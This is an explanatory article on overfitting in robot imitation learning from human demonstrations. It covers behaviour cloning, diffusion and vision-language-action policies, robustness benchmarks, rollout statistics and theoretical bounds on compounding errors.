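# Overfitting in imitation learning from human demonstrations, and whether diversity objectives reduce it

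## Learning a policy from human demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone who can already do it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for the field. Engineers use it for skills that are easier to show than to write down as rules, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup. Its best-known weakness is overfitting, where the trained system often works under the conditions of the recordings but fails outside them. One proposed remedy is to reward the system during training for behaving in varied ways.

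### A robot arm, a cup and 100 demonstrations

Suppose an operator teleoperates a robot arm, steering it with a joystick or a second arm, and places a cup on a saucer 100 times while a computer records each demonstration. The *state* is the full physical situation, including the positions and speeds of the arm and the cup, the cup's weight, and how slippery its sides are. The arm's computer receives only an *observation*, here a camera image and the joint sensor readings, which don't include the cup's weight. An *action* is one command, such as a target angle for each of six joints plus a width for the gripper, seven numbers in all. A *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, is the learned rule that maps an observation $o$ to an action $a$, or to a probability for each possible action; $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of a neural network. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement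 and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses these standard definitions but, for simplicity, gives the policy the full state.

If the arm takes 50 commands a second and one placement lasts ten seconds, the task has a *horizon* of $H = 500$ decisions. A *rollout* is one complete run of the learned policy acting on its own. The 100 demonstrations contain 50,000 pairs of observation and action, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the cup started in only 100 places.

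### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use the pairs is behaviour cloning: treat them as a supervised learning problem and train the policy to predict the operator's action from the observation. With $M$ pairs, the loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid o_j)$$

The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the operator actually did. Many implementations minimise squared error instead, which is a special case. Let the policy be a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(o)$ and the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ action dimensions. Then

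$$-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = \frac{\lVert a - \mu_\theta(o)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

Since $\sigma$ is fixed, the last term is constant and the factor $1/(2\sigma^2)$ only changes the scale, so any $\theta$ that minimises the squared error also minimises the loss.

The special case assumes that each observation has one right action and that the operator's actions scatter around it. If a bowl sits between the cup and the saucer, the operator might pass the bowl on the left in 50 demonstrations and on the right in the other 50. Each of these ways of doing the task is a *mode*. Squared error pulls the prediction towards the mean of the two modes, which goes into the bowl. Absolute error favours the median of each coordinate instead, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that this too can combine coordinates into a movement that does not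 work.

The loss also doesn't account for what happens after an action. It averages over observations that resulted from the operator's actions, but in a rollout the policy's actions produce the next observation, and small errors can lead the arm into situations unlike any the operator recorded.

### Three alternatives to behaviour cloning

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to explain the demonstrator's actions by finding a reward (or, with the sign reversed, a cost) under which they are the best behaviour. It then trains a policy by trial and error to do well on that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that such a cost ranks whole trajectories, so compounding single-step errors are not a problem. Many of these algorithms need a lot of computation because they repeatedly solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop.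 The approach can also overfit, because if the family of possible cost functions is flexible enough, many of them will fit a finite set of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon add a penalty to address this.

Their own method, GAIL, skips the search for a reward that explains the demonstrator. It trains two networks against each other. A discriminator $D(s,a)$ receives pairs of state and action and estimates the probability that a pair came from the policy and not from the demonstrator. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step towards pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's, and the two steps alternate. The objective is

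$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \underset{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] \; + \underset{(s,a)\sim\pi}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] \; - \; \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the learned policy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are, with a weight $\lambda$ that may be zero. The comparison takes in the states that the policy itself reaches, so a rollout in which the cup drifts to one side costs something even if each single action looked reasonable. On nine simulated control tasks, with trained policies in place of human demonstrators, Ho and Ermon found that GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance on the harder ones. It matched the demonstrator on a simulated humanoid at every dataset size, where behaviour cloning never passed 60%. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations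 on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as it had taken to train the demonstrators from rewards, which on a physical arm means a great many dropped cups.

Interactive imitation keeps the supervised loss but trains on states the learner reaches by acting, with the expert supplying the correct action for each. DAgger is the standard algorithm. In some variants the robot requests help when its own estimates seem unreliable, and in others a person watches and takes over. Unlike behaviour cloning and GAIL, all of these methods need the expert during training. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, call such labelling time-consuming and unnatural through a teleoperation interface.

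### The policies behind most of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues wanted precise two-handed skills, such as slotting a battery into a remote control, from about 50 demonstrations per task. Their policy, the action-chunking transformer or ACT, predicts the next $k$ actions together. The robot carries out this *action chunk* before it observes again, so with $k = 100$ the cup task shrinks from 500 decisions to five. In simulation the average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, and dipped slightly with longer ones. (A refinement predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions.)

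To model variety in the demonstrations, ACT also trains an encoder network that compresses each demonstrated chunk into a short vector meant to capture the operator's style on that occasion. The policy receives this vector as an extra input during training. An input that selects which behaviour a policy performs is called a *latent code*. At run time ACT sets the vector to zero, so the same observation always gives the same chunk, and the policy cannot go left round the bowl in one rollout and right in the next from the same start. The original paper still reported that removing the encoder cut average success with human demonstrations in simulation from 35.3% to 2%. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the comparison with the original code and could not reproduce the drop. Over ten pairs of training runs, the encoder's advantage was 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence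 interval from −7.0 to +13.6. The vector also did little to help the trained network reconstruct the demonstrated actions. Kang tested only in simulation, and the results do not rule out a modest effect in either direction, but ACT's success looks like evidence for chunking rather than for modelling the operator's variety.

Diffusion policies do represent variety. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, add random noise to a demonstrated chunk $A$ and train a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise from the corrupted chunk and the observation:

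$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon^k - \varepsilon_\theta(o, A + \varepsilon^k, k)\rVert^2$$

Here $k$ is the noise level, not the chunk length. At run time the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time until a usable chunk remains. The training loss is again squared error, but the policy does not steer into the bowl, because a partly denoised chunk already leans left or right and the average correction from there moves it further to the same side. In a test where the robot could push a T-shaped block from either side, the policy learned both modes and kept to one within each rollout. Two rival methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either. Across 15 tasks, Chi and colleagues report an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods.

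Flow policies are closely related to diffusion policies. The network learns a velocity that carries a noise sample along a straight line to an action chunk, and at run time the policy follows that velocity in a few steps (ten for the model $\pi_0$). Gao and colleagues show that with such a path, predicting the velocity, the noise or the clean action is equivalent. They also report that one large model did about equally well on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with a diffusion output and with plain absolute-error regression, which is a reason for caution about the benefits of both diffusion and flow. Representing several modes helps when the task has several that the observation and instruction leave open.

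Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, start from a large model pretrained on images and text and learn to produce robot actions from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the blue saucer". Some generate actions as tokens, the units that language models output, so their behaviour cloning loss has the same form as the loss used in supervised fine-tuning of a chatbot. $\pi_0$ is a VLA with a flow output. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) presents the successor to $\pi_0$ as a model with "open-world generalization". This successor uses explicit text for the current subtask and learns from web data and subtask data as well as robot recordings. Gao and colleagues caution against crediting the gains of such models to size alone, since the models also differ in training data, action format and test conditions. Fine-tuning a VLA on 100 cup placements is still behaviour cloning on a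 narrow dataset, though from a better starting point.

### ALVINN, a driving network from 1988

Pomerleau anticipated the problem of drifting off the demonstrated path in *ALVINN* (1988), which describes a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University using a camera and a laser range finder. He trained it on 1,200 simulated road images, with the road at many positions and angles, and it drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. He wanted next to train it on a human driver's steering, but expected that the recordings would never show how to get back to the middle of the road, because a good driver stays there.

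Pomerleau's follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, solved this problem. Software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the steering direction for each shifted view. One frame of good driving became 15 examples, 14 of them off centre. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not seen. This method works only when a formula can give the right correction, and there is no such formula for a cup slipping in a gripper.

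Pomerleau ran into other problems that have since become familiar. Training on a long straight road made the network lose its ability to take curves, so he kept a buffer of 200 varied scenes and replaced only some of them with each new frame. One input recorded whether the road had been lighter than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to report the same for the current image. Because the two almost always agreed, he set that input to random values early in training to keep the network from simply copying it to the output. At a fork, the network could produce two widely different directions at once, which made the steering swing between them. This was another case of the bowl problem.

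### Three kinds of overfitting

A policy can overfit to the few demonstrations it was trained on. For example, it reproduces the operator's movements for the 100 recorded cup positions but misses a cup placed between two of them. This is overfitting in the textbook sense, because the policy performs worse on new data from the same source than on its training data. More demonstrations of the same kind reduce it.

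Collecting more demonstrations of this kind does not eliminate overfitting to the states the demonstrator visited. A skilled operator never lets the cup tilt, so even a million recordings contain no tilted cup, and the policy has no example of what to do with one. It may still predict actions very accurately on new recordings. It lacks data from states off the demonstrated path, which Pomerleau's shifted images supplied.

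The remaining kind is overfitting *to incidental features of the recordings*. For example, the operator may lean forward just before letting go of the cup, casting a shadow across the table. The policy may then learn to open the gripper when the shadow appears. An input that predicts the demonstrator's action without being the reason for it is called a *shortcut*; ALVINN's light-or-dark unit was one. More recordings in the same room with the same operator contain the same shadow, so they neither remove nor reveal the fault.

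Statisticians would reserve "overfitting" for the textbook case and call the other two failures under a changed distribution. The distinction matters because the three faults have different remedies and a failed rollout seldom shows which one caused it. A gripper may close on air because the cup was in an unusual position, the policy made an earlier error, or a shadow was missing.

### Three meanings of diversity

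"Diversity" is just as ambiguous. *Data diversity* is variation in the demonstrations, such as different cups, tables, operators, starting positions and routes. Another 100 demonstrations of placing the same cup on the same table increase the quantity of data but add little diversity.

Diversity *in the policy's behaviour* means that the policy can do the task in more than one way. Varied data do not guarantee it. The squared-error policy was trained on demonstrations that pass the bowl on both sides, but it passes on neither. Even a policy that can represent several modes may lose all but one or a few of them in training, which is called *mode collapse*.

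A *diversity objective* is a term in the training objective that rewards behaviours for differing from one another. In the simplest form, the policy is trained to minimise $\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Diffusion policies produce varied behaviour without such a term. A policy can also raise $\mathcal{D}$ through movements that no one demonstrated and that make the task fail. GAIL's entropy term is an early example of a related objective. It rewards unpredictable actions, which can include trembling in a robot's gripper. Ho and Ermon used it in only one of their nine tasks, where it slightly improved performance with four demonstrations.

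## Testing whether a policy has overfitted its demonstrations

A policy can place the cup perfectly in the room where the operator recorded the demonstrations and still have overfitted them. To find out, a tester moves away from the recordings in stages:

1. Measure the prediction loss on demonstrations kept out of training.
2. Run the policy on the arm under the recorded conditions, with the same cup, table and lighting.
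3. Change one factor, such as the tablecloth, and run the policy again.
4. Change several factors together.

A much higher loss on the held-out demonstrations than on the training ones suggests overfitting in the standard sense. If the held-out loss is low but the arm fails under the conditions in which the demonstrations were recorded, small errors have probably carried it into states the operator never visited. If the arm succeeds under those conditions but fails with a new tablecloth, the policy probably depended on the old one. These interpretations are only rough.

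### Prediction loss on held-out demonstrations

Testers should hold out whole demonstrations, not random frames, because neighbouring frames are very similar. In imitation learning, the held-out loss, or validation loss, works badly for choosing which *checkpoint* (saved version of the model) to keep, although engineers use it this way in most supervised learning.

In the study usually known as robomimic, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), six people used smartphones to steer simulated arms through tasks such as moving a can between bins. Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on 90% of the demonstrations and, at regular intervals during training, ran the current checkpoint 50 times. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on the other 10% (the validation loss) did much worse than the best checkpoint, and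 so did the last one. The shortfall ranged from 10% to 100% of the best success rate, where 100% means the chosen policy never succeeded. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, the shortfall from using validation loss alone was 50% to 100%.

The shortfalls at the low end of the range could be partly due to luck. Policies that received exact object positions instead of images had 40 checkpoints each. If all 40 had a true success rate of 70%, the luckiest would still score about 83% in its 50 rollouts, and a typical one would look about 16% worse. This effect can't explain shortfalls of 50% or more.

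The earlier bowl example shows how the loss can rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose half of the held-out demonstrations pass the bowl on the left, at a sideways position of −1, and half pass it on the right, at +1. A policy that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1 on every demonstration and always hits the bowl. A policy that always goes left never hits the bowl, but its squared error is 0 on half of the demonstrations and 4 on the other half, so its average loss is 2, twice that of the first policy.

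Because the loss is averaged over frames, a policy can have a low loss and still get the gripper closure wrong, which takes up only a few of the 500 decisions in a cup placement. The held-out demonstrations also contain the operator's shadow, so testing on them can't reveal whether the policy relies on it.

### Rollouts under the recorded conditions

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tests four kinds of policy on an SO-101, a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The task was to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations, and Cowling arranged 200 of them into nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, so that all policies at a given size learned from the same recordings. ACT and a diffusion policy started from scratch, while $\pi_{0.5}$ and the much smaller SmolVLA were pretrained VLAs. Each policy had 30 seconds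 to complete the task from each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls. The table gives successes out of rollouts.

| Demonstrations | ACT | $\pi_{0.5}$ | SmolVLA | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/40 (3%) | 16/40 (40%) | 2/40 (5%) | 0/20 (0%) |
| 25 | 11/40 (28%) | 28/40 (70%) | 4/40 (10%) | 6/20 (30%) |
| 50 | 18/40 (45%) | 27/40 (68%) | 21/40 (53%) | 25/50 (50%) |
| 100 | 37/40 (93%) | 30/40 (75%) | 14/40 (35%) | 6/30 (20%) |
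| 200 | 35/40 (88%) | 29/40 (73%) | 15/40 (38%) | 12/30 (40%) |

ACT's results look like typical overfitting that more data fixed. With 12 demonstrations, the gripper usually closed beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100 it reached the ball in 59 of 60 rollouts (a count that includes ten extra arrangements). Pretraining gave $\pi_{0.5}$ a much higher success rate than ACT when data were scarce, but that rate barely rose after 25 demonstrations, and most of the remaining failures happened during the grasp.

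Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed, so a policy trained on 12 demonstrations saw each frame about 17 times as often as one trained on 200. The larger sets may have needed longer training, so the flat parts of the table aren't necessarily ceilings.

SmolVLA and the diffusion policy often failed by not moving at all. The operator had typically waited 2.8 seconds before starting each demonstration, and the diffusion policy apparently learned to stay in the starting position. It never started in 106 of 110 rollouts. After Cowling cut the pause from its demonstrations and retrained it, it never started in 15 of 150, and the table shows these later results. SmolVLA, which trained on the uncut recordings, never started in 94 of 200. When it did start, its success rate rose to 66% with 50 demonstrations and stayed at about that level, so the fall in its column comes from failing to start,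 not from worse handling of the ball. ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on the same uncut recordings and always started. Cowling has no full explanation for the difference.

The result for $\pi_{0.5}$ also depended heavily on how Cowling fine-tuned it. The table shows the version in which he trained all of the weights in the part of the network that produces actions, about 17% of the model's total. An earlier version used low-rank adaptation, which trained only 0.07% of the weights, and it succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts. Testing that version with unfamiliar objects would not have shown whether it had overfitted, because it could hardly do the task with familiar ones.

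The test conditions were close to the recorded ones but not identical. All the test arrangements lay inside the area the demonstrations covered, but the room was about half as bright as during recording.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

With 100 demonstrations ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 rollouts, or 92.5%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, and a 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range. The simplest formula gives 84% to 101%, which can't be right. Wilson's formula avoids this problem. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ rollouts, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

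$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.925$ and $n = 40$ this is $(0.973 \pm 0.095)/1.096$, or about 80% to 97%.

The corresponding interval for $\pi_{0.5}$, with 30 successes in 40, is 60% to 86%. The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether ACT is better, so we need an interval for the difference. Newcombe's method, which builds one from the two Wilson intervals, gives ACT an advantage of about 1 to 33 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, gives $p = 0.07$. So ACT may be far better or hardly better at all. As a rule of thumb, Cowling treats differences under about 25 points as unresolved with 40 rollouts per policy.

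Many robot papers test each policy with a small number of rollouts, so chance can strongly affect the scores. Cowling ran 12 pairs of tests, with the same checkpoint attempting the same ten arrangements in both tests of a pair. The two scores differed by 2 out of 10 on average, and 40 of the 120 arrangements had a different outcome the second time. If a policy succeeds at placing a cup on the tablecloth used in the demonstrations and fails once on a new one, the change of tablecloth may not have caused the failure. Two policies with ten rollouts each have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

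Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. A tester needs about 200 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 90% from one of 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 seconds per attempt and 20 seconds to put the balls back, that can take nearly three hours per policy, and the tester has to repeat it for every tablecloth. Extra rollouts on the same ten arrangements reduce the uncertainty only for those ten, and don't show what happens when the ball is somewhere else.

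### Changing one factor at a time

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested for overfitting using a simulated robot that pushes coloured shapes around a flat workspace. The demonstrations covered one version of each task, and the test versions changed the colours, shapes, layout or physics. The existing algorithms tested, including behaviour cloning and GAIL, overfitted heavily to the demonstrated version. Standard remedies such as random changes to the training images helped with narrow visual differences, but not enough when the new version required substantially different movements.

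Today's much larger models have a similar weakness. Many VLA papers use LIBERO, whose standard test repeats the training tasks with shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. Models routinely score above 90% on it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retested three of these models, $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and the openly released VLA OpenVLA, with altered objects, positions, instructions, goals and surroundings, using 50 rollouts per task. When the objects started in different places, $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA scored zero on one of the benchmark's task suites and $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 38%. $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA stopped succeeding once the object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the limit was about 0.4.

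Changes to an object's appearance or to the wording of an instruction reduced performance less, but this is weak evidence of robustness. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with nonsense, the arm made nearly the same movements, and a policy that ignores its instruction will pass any test that only rewords it.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark, shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. Morgan and colleagues trained ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ on 28 one-armed and two-armed tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. They then applied 19 kinds of change, most of them one at a time, and ran 200 rollouts for each task and change. Rewording the instruction lowered ACT's average success by less than 1%, and random English words had almost as little effect. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT was not using the instruction, which is possible if the scene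 alone shows which task to perform. $\pi_{0.5}$ did use the instruction, so these changes lowered its success much more. On the two-armed tasks, rewording cut its successes by 64% and random words cut them by 91%.

The pattern was reversed for visual changes, such as new colours, lighting or camera positions. These lowered the success rate by about 29% on average for ACT and by 8% to 10% for $\pi_{0.5}$, whose image network is much larger and was trained on a great deal of web data. Randomising the objects' starting poses was a serious problem for both.

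These comparisons need care because the two models had different success rates before any changes. ACT's was 29% on the one-armed tasks and 45% on the two-armed ones, against 21% and 13% for $\pi_{0.5}$. A low success rate can't fall much further. Morgan and colleagues left tasks with a baseline under 10% out of the averages for each change, but this only partly solves the problem. They also report some declines in percentage points and others as a share of the baseline, so it is safer to compare the two models under one kind of change than to compare different kinds. Their demonstrations came from motion-planning software, which has no human habits such as pausing before a movement, so the benchmark can't show whether a policy has overfitted to such habits.

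Morgan and colleagues also checked the simulation against a real arm, using ACT on five tasks under seven conditions with 20 trials each. Simulated success rates explained only about half of the variation in real success rates ($R^2 = 0.49$). The simulation better predicted what share of the policy's baseline success remained after a change, with an average error of 12 percentage points. That is accurate enough to find large weaknesses, but not to choose between two policies that score within a few points of each other.

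The size of a change matters as much as its kind. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested two models under 268 settings of 33 properties. Each score is the percentage of its undisturbed performance that the model kept, so 100 means no loss. The average score stayed between 92 and 103 across the settings for diffuse lighting, but ranged from 14 to 89 across the settings for the robot's initial state. A report that a policy "is robust to its starting position" therefore means little unless it states how far that position was moved.

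### Changing several factors together

In a real kitchen, the tablecloth, the lighting and the cup may all be new at once. Suppose the cup policy keeps 80% of its original success rate with a new tablecloth and 80% under a new lamp. If the two changes cause failures independently, it should keep about 64% with both. A result of 30% would mean the changes interact. For example, the new lamp might cast a shadow on the new cloth that hides the rim of the cup, even though neither change hides it alone.

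Xiao and colleagues tested combinations of changes on 12 vision-language-action models in 270 simulated scenes. They sorted the changes into three categories: what the cameras see, how the scene is laid out, and how the robot carries out its commands. On average, the models kept 16.5% of their undisturbed performance with changes from one category, 8.5% with changes from two, and 2.9% with changes from all three.

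The combinations behind these figures are harder than typical ones, because Xiao and colleagues picked those that greatly reduced the performance of two reference models without bringing both to zero. The number of individual changes also grew from two to four to eight, so the decline isn't due to the extra categories alone. The change in the models' ranking is harder to attribute to these choices. X-VLA kept 52% of its performance under the first combination, the best of the 12 models, but only 3.5% under the second, where $\pi_{0.5}$ kept 18%. Testing only the first combination would therefore have led to choosing the wrong model for the second.

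The results can also guide the collection of new demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues took scenes in which all 12 models had failed, recorded successful runs in some of them, and fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on those runs. In held-out scenes, its score under the four-change combination rose by 31.8 points. Fine-tuning on a larger set of runs with single changes raised it by only 10.9 points. But the held-out test had only 11 scenes, with the same four kinds of change as the training data. It shows that the model learned to handle kinds of change it had trained on. Another test would be needed to find out whether it can handle a fifth kind.

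### Tasks outside the demonstrations

The hardest tests change the task itself. Xiao and colleagues also ran the 12 models on new tasks, without disturbances or extra training. Average success was 32.9% on tasks that followed the structure, layouts and instruction style of LIBERO's training data, and 7.2% on tasks that departed from them. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported success rate of 99.1% on the standard LIBERO test, scored 8.0% overall on the new tasks.

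In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark in which the robot has to work out the task from a video of a person doing it. They tested nine models in simulation, some with several image encoders, and none exceeded 13% success on five tasks that the models had not trained on. ACT succeeded in 81% of rollouts on the tasks it had trained on and 2% on the new ones, even though the new ones were simpler. A fresh ACT policy trained on ten demonstrations of each new task reached 76%, so the movements themselves were not the obstacle. They also tested four of the models on real robots, where the best one reached 29% on new tasks without further training.

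The benchmark also has four levels of mismatch between the video and the robot's surroundings. If the person in the video makes tea with a tea bag, the robot may have the same objects in the same places, the tea bag in a new position, loose tea leaves, or only matcha powder, which it has to stir in. After fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task, the four models tested on real robots averaged 42%, 42%, 39% and 29% at the four levels. Most of the final drop came from XSkill, a method that learns a shared representation of human and robot movements, which fell from 56% at the third level to 29% at the fourth. The average for the other three fell from 33% to 29%, but there were too few trials to tell whether that difference is real. Because the models received equal amounts of training data for every level, the drop reflects overfitting to familiar scenes less than the difficulty of inferring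 a purpose from a video. The failures on new tasks are clearer evidence of overfitting.

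## How small errors grow into failure

In a rollout, one mistake can lead to many more. Theorists have shown that the damage can grow with the horizon $H$ at rates ranging from almost zero to exponential, depending on the physics of the task, the kind of policy, and how much of the space around the demonstrated path the recordings cover.

### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

Suppose a task takes $H = 100$ steps, and at each step the policy has a 1% chance ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) of choosing a wrong action. Suppose also that after its first error, the policy gets every later step wrong. The chance that it finishes the task without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

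For the first error to come at step $t$, the policy must get $t-1$ steps right and then one wrong, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. It then loses $H-t+1$ steps, counting the wrong one. Adding this up over all $t$ gives the average loss:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;=\; H - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

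Here that is about 37 steps. (It matches the 37% above only because $\varepsilon H = 1$.) If an error affected only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be one step.

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ is never more than 1, so leaving it out gives a simpler upper bound of $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$, or about 50 steps. This bound grows with the square of the horizon. With the same 1% error rate, the policy loses an average of 0.53 steps on a 10-step task and 1.97 on a 20-step task, nearly four times as many. The cup task has 500 decisions, so under these assumptions only 0.7% of runs would be free of errors. To raise that to 90%, the policy could make only about one error in 4,700 decisions.

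Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the general result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restated it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In their version, the policy's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $H^2\varepsilon$, where the loss at each step is between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the average error rate on states the demonstrator visits. In the example, this bound is 100 steps, the whole task. It is twice the earlier bound because $\varepsilon$ is an average. A policy that always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right on the demonstrator's path also has an error rate of 1%, and it can fail on all 100 steps.

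The quadratic growth also depends on the policy being unable to recover. Suppose the demonstrator could take over after any single wrong action and lose at most $u$ steps. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uH\varepsilon$. In the example, that is at most three steps if $u = 3$. But $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate on states the policy itself reaches. Behaviour cloning doesn't measure that rate, and DAgger collects its extra labels to reduce it.

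### How many demonstrations a long task needs

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that for every learner given $n$ demonstrations, there is some task with $|S|$ possible states on which it falls short of the demonstrator by at least a constant times $|S|H^2/n$. Doubling the horizon $H$ therefore takes four times as many demonstrations to keep the same guarantee.

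Some states never appear in the recordings. A state that comes up in one run out of $n$ has about a 37% chance of being absent from all $n$ demonstrations. If there are many such states, the policy reaches one that was never demonstrated with probability roughly $|S|/n$ per step, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Substituting this for $\varepsilon$ in $H^2\varepsilon$ gives $|S|H^2/n$.

Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, so in the worst case no other method that uses only demonstrations can do much better. Even asking the expert for help during practice runs doesn't improve the worst case. But knowing the physics of the task does, and Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this knowledge to reduce the growth to $H^{3/2}$ or less.

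Their lower bound is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's original argument because it applies to every learner. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task on which a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ does badly, but behaviour cloning learns that task perfectly from a single demonstration. The new bound assumes that states are like separate entries in a table, so learning what to do in one reveals nothing about its neighbours. It also assumes that the demonstrator may follow a different rule at each step. A neural network usually applies the same parameters at every step, and this difference matters a great deal.

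### Log loss and whole runs

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) removed much of the dependence on the horizon without changing the usual training method. They analysed behaviour cloning with log loss (the negative log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ defined earlier) and compared whole runs instead of single steps.

Let $q$ be the probability that the policy and the demonstrator would choose different actions at least once during a run. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states, so $q$ is the same whether the policy or the demonstrator is in control. If a run can earn a reward of at most $R$, the policy's average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $Rq$. This holds however badly the policy behaves after the first disagreement.

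A policy with a 1% error rate at each of 100 steps disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in 63% of runs. The chance that it matches the demonstrator throughout ten demonstrations is $0.37^{10}$, or less than one in 20,000. Longer demonstrations give the policy more chances to make an error, so fewer of them are needed to reveal a disagreement.

Log loss makes use of this evidence. The log-probability of a demonstrated run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, plus terms that don't depend on the policy. Minimising the loss therefore selects the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most likely. Let $\Pi$ be the *policy class*, the set of policies that training can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ their number. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

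$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about $140R/n$. So 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 10% of $R$, whether the task has 100 steps or 500. (A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so the formula is better for showing what matters than for planning a recording session.)

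The next table gives the bounds up to constant factors. With *parameter sharing*, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as in nearly all practical systems. Without it, the policy has a separate rule for each step $h$, chosen from its own class $\Pi_h$. Rewards are sparse if the maximum total reward $R$ for a run is fixed, such as one point for placing a cup on the saucer, and dense if every step can earn a point, so that $R = H$.

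| | With parameter sharing | Without parameter sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $HR\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert) / n$ |
| Dense rewards | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $H^2\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert) / n$ |

The bound still grows quadratically with $H$ only when rewards are dense and there is no sharing, the case that Rajaraman and colleagues studied. With dense rewards and sharing, it grows in proportion to $H$, simply because a longer run has more reward to lose.

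The analysis also covers human operators, who don't always act the same way in the same state. For them, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and with dense rewards the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed shortfall can again grow with $H^2$. But the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term depends on how much the operator's choices differ in *value*. If passing the bowl on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right, choosing between them at random adds nothing to that term.

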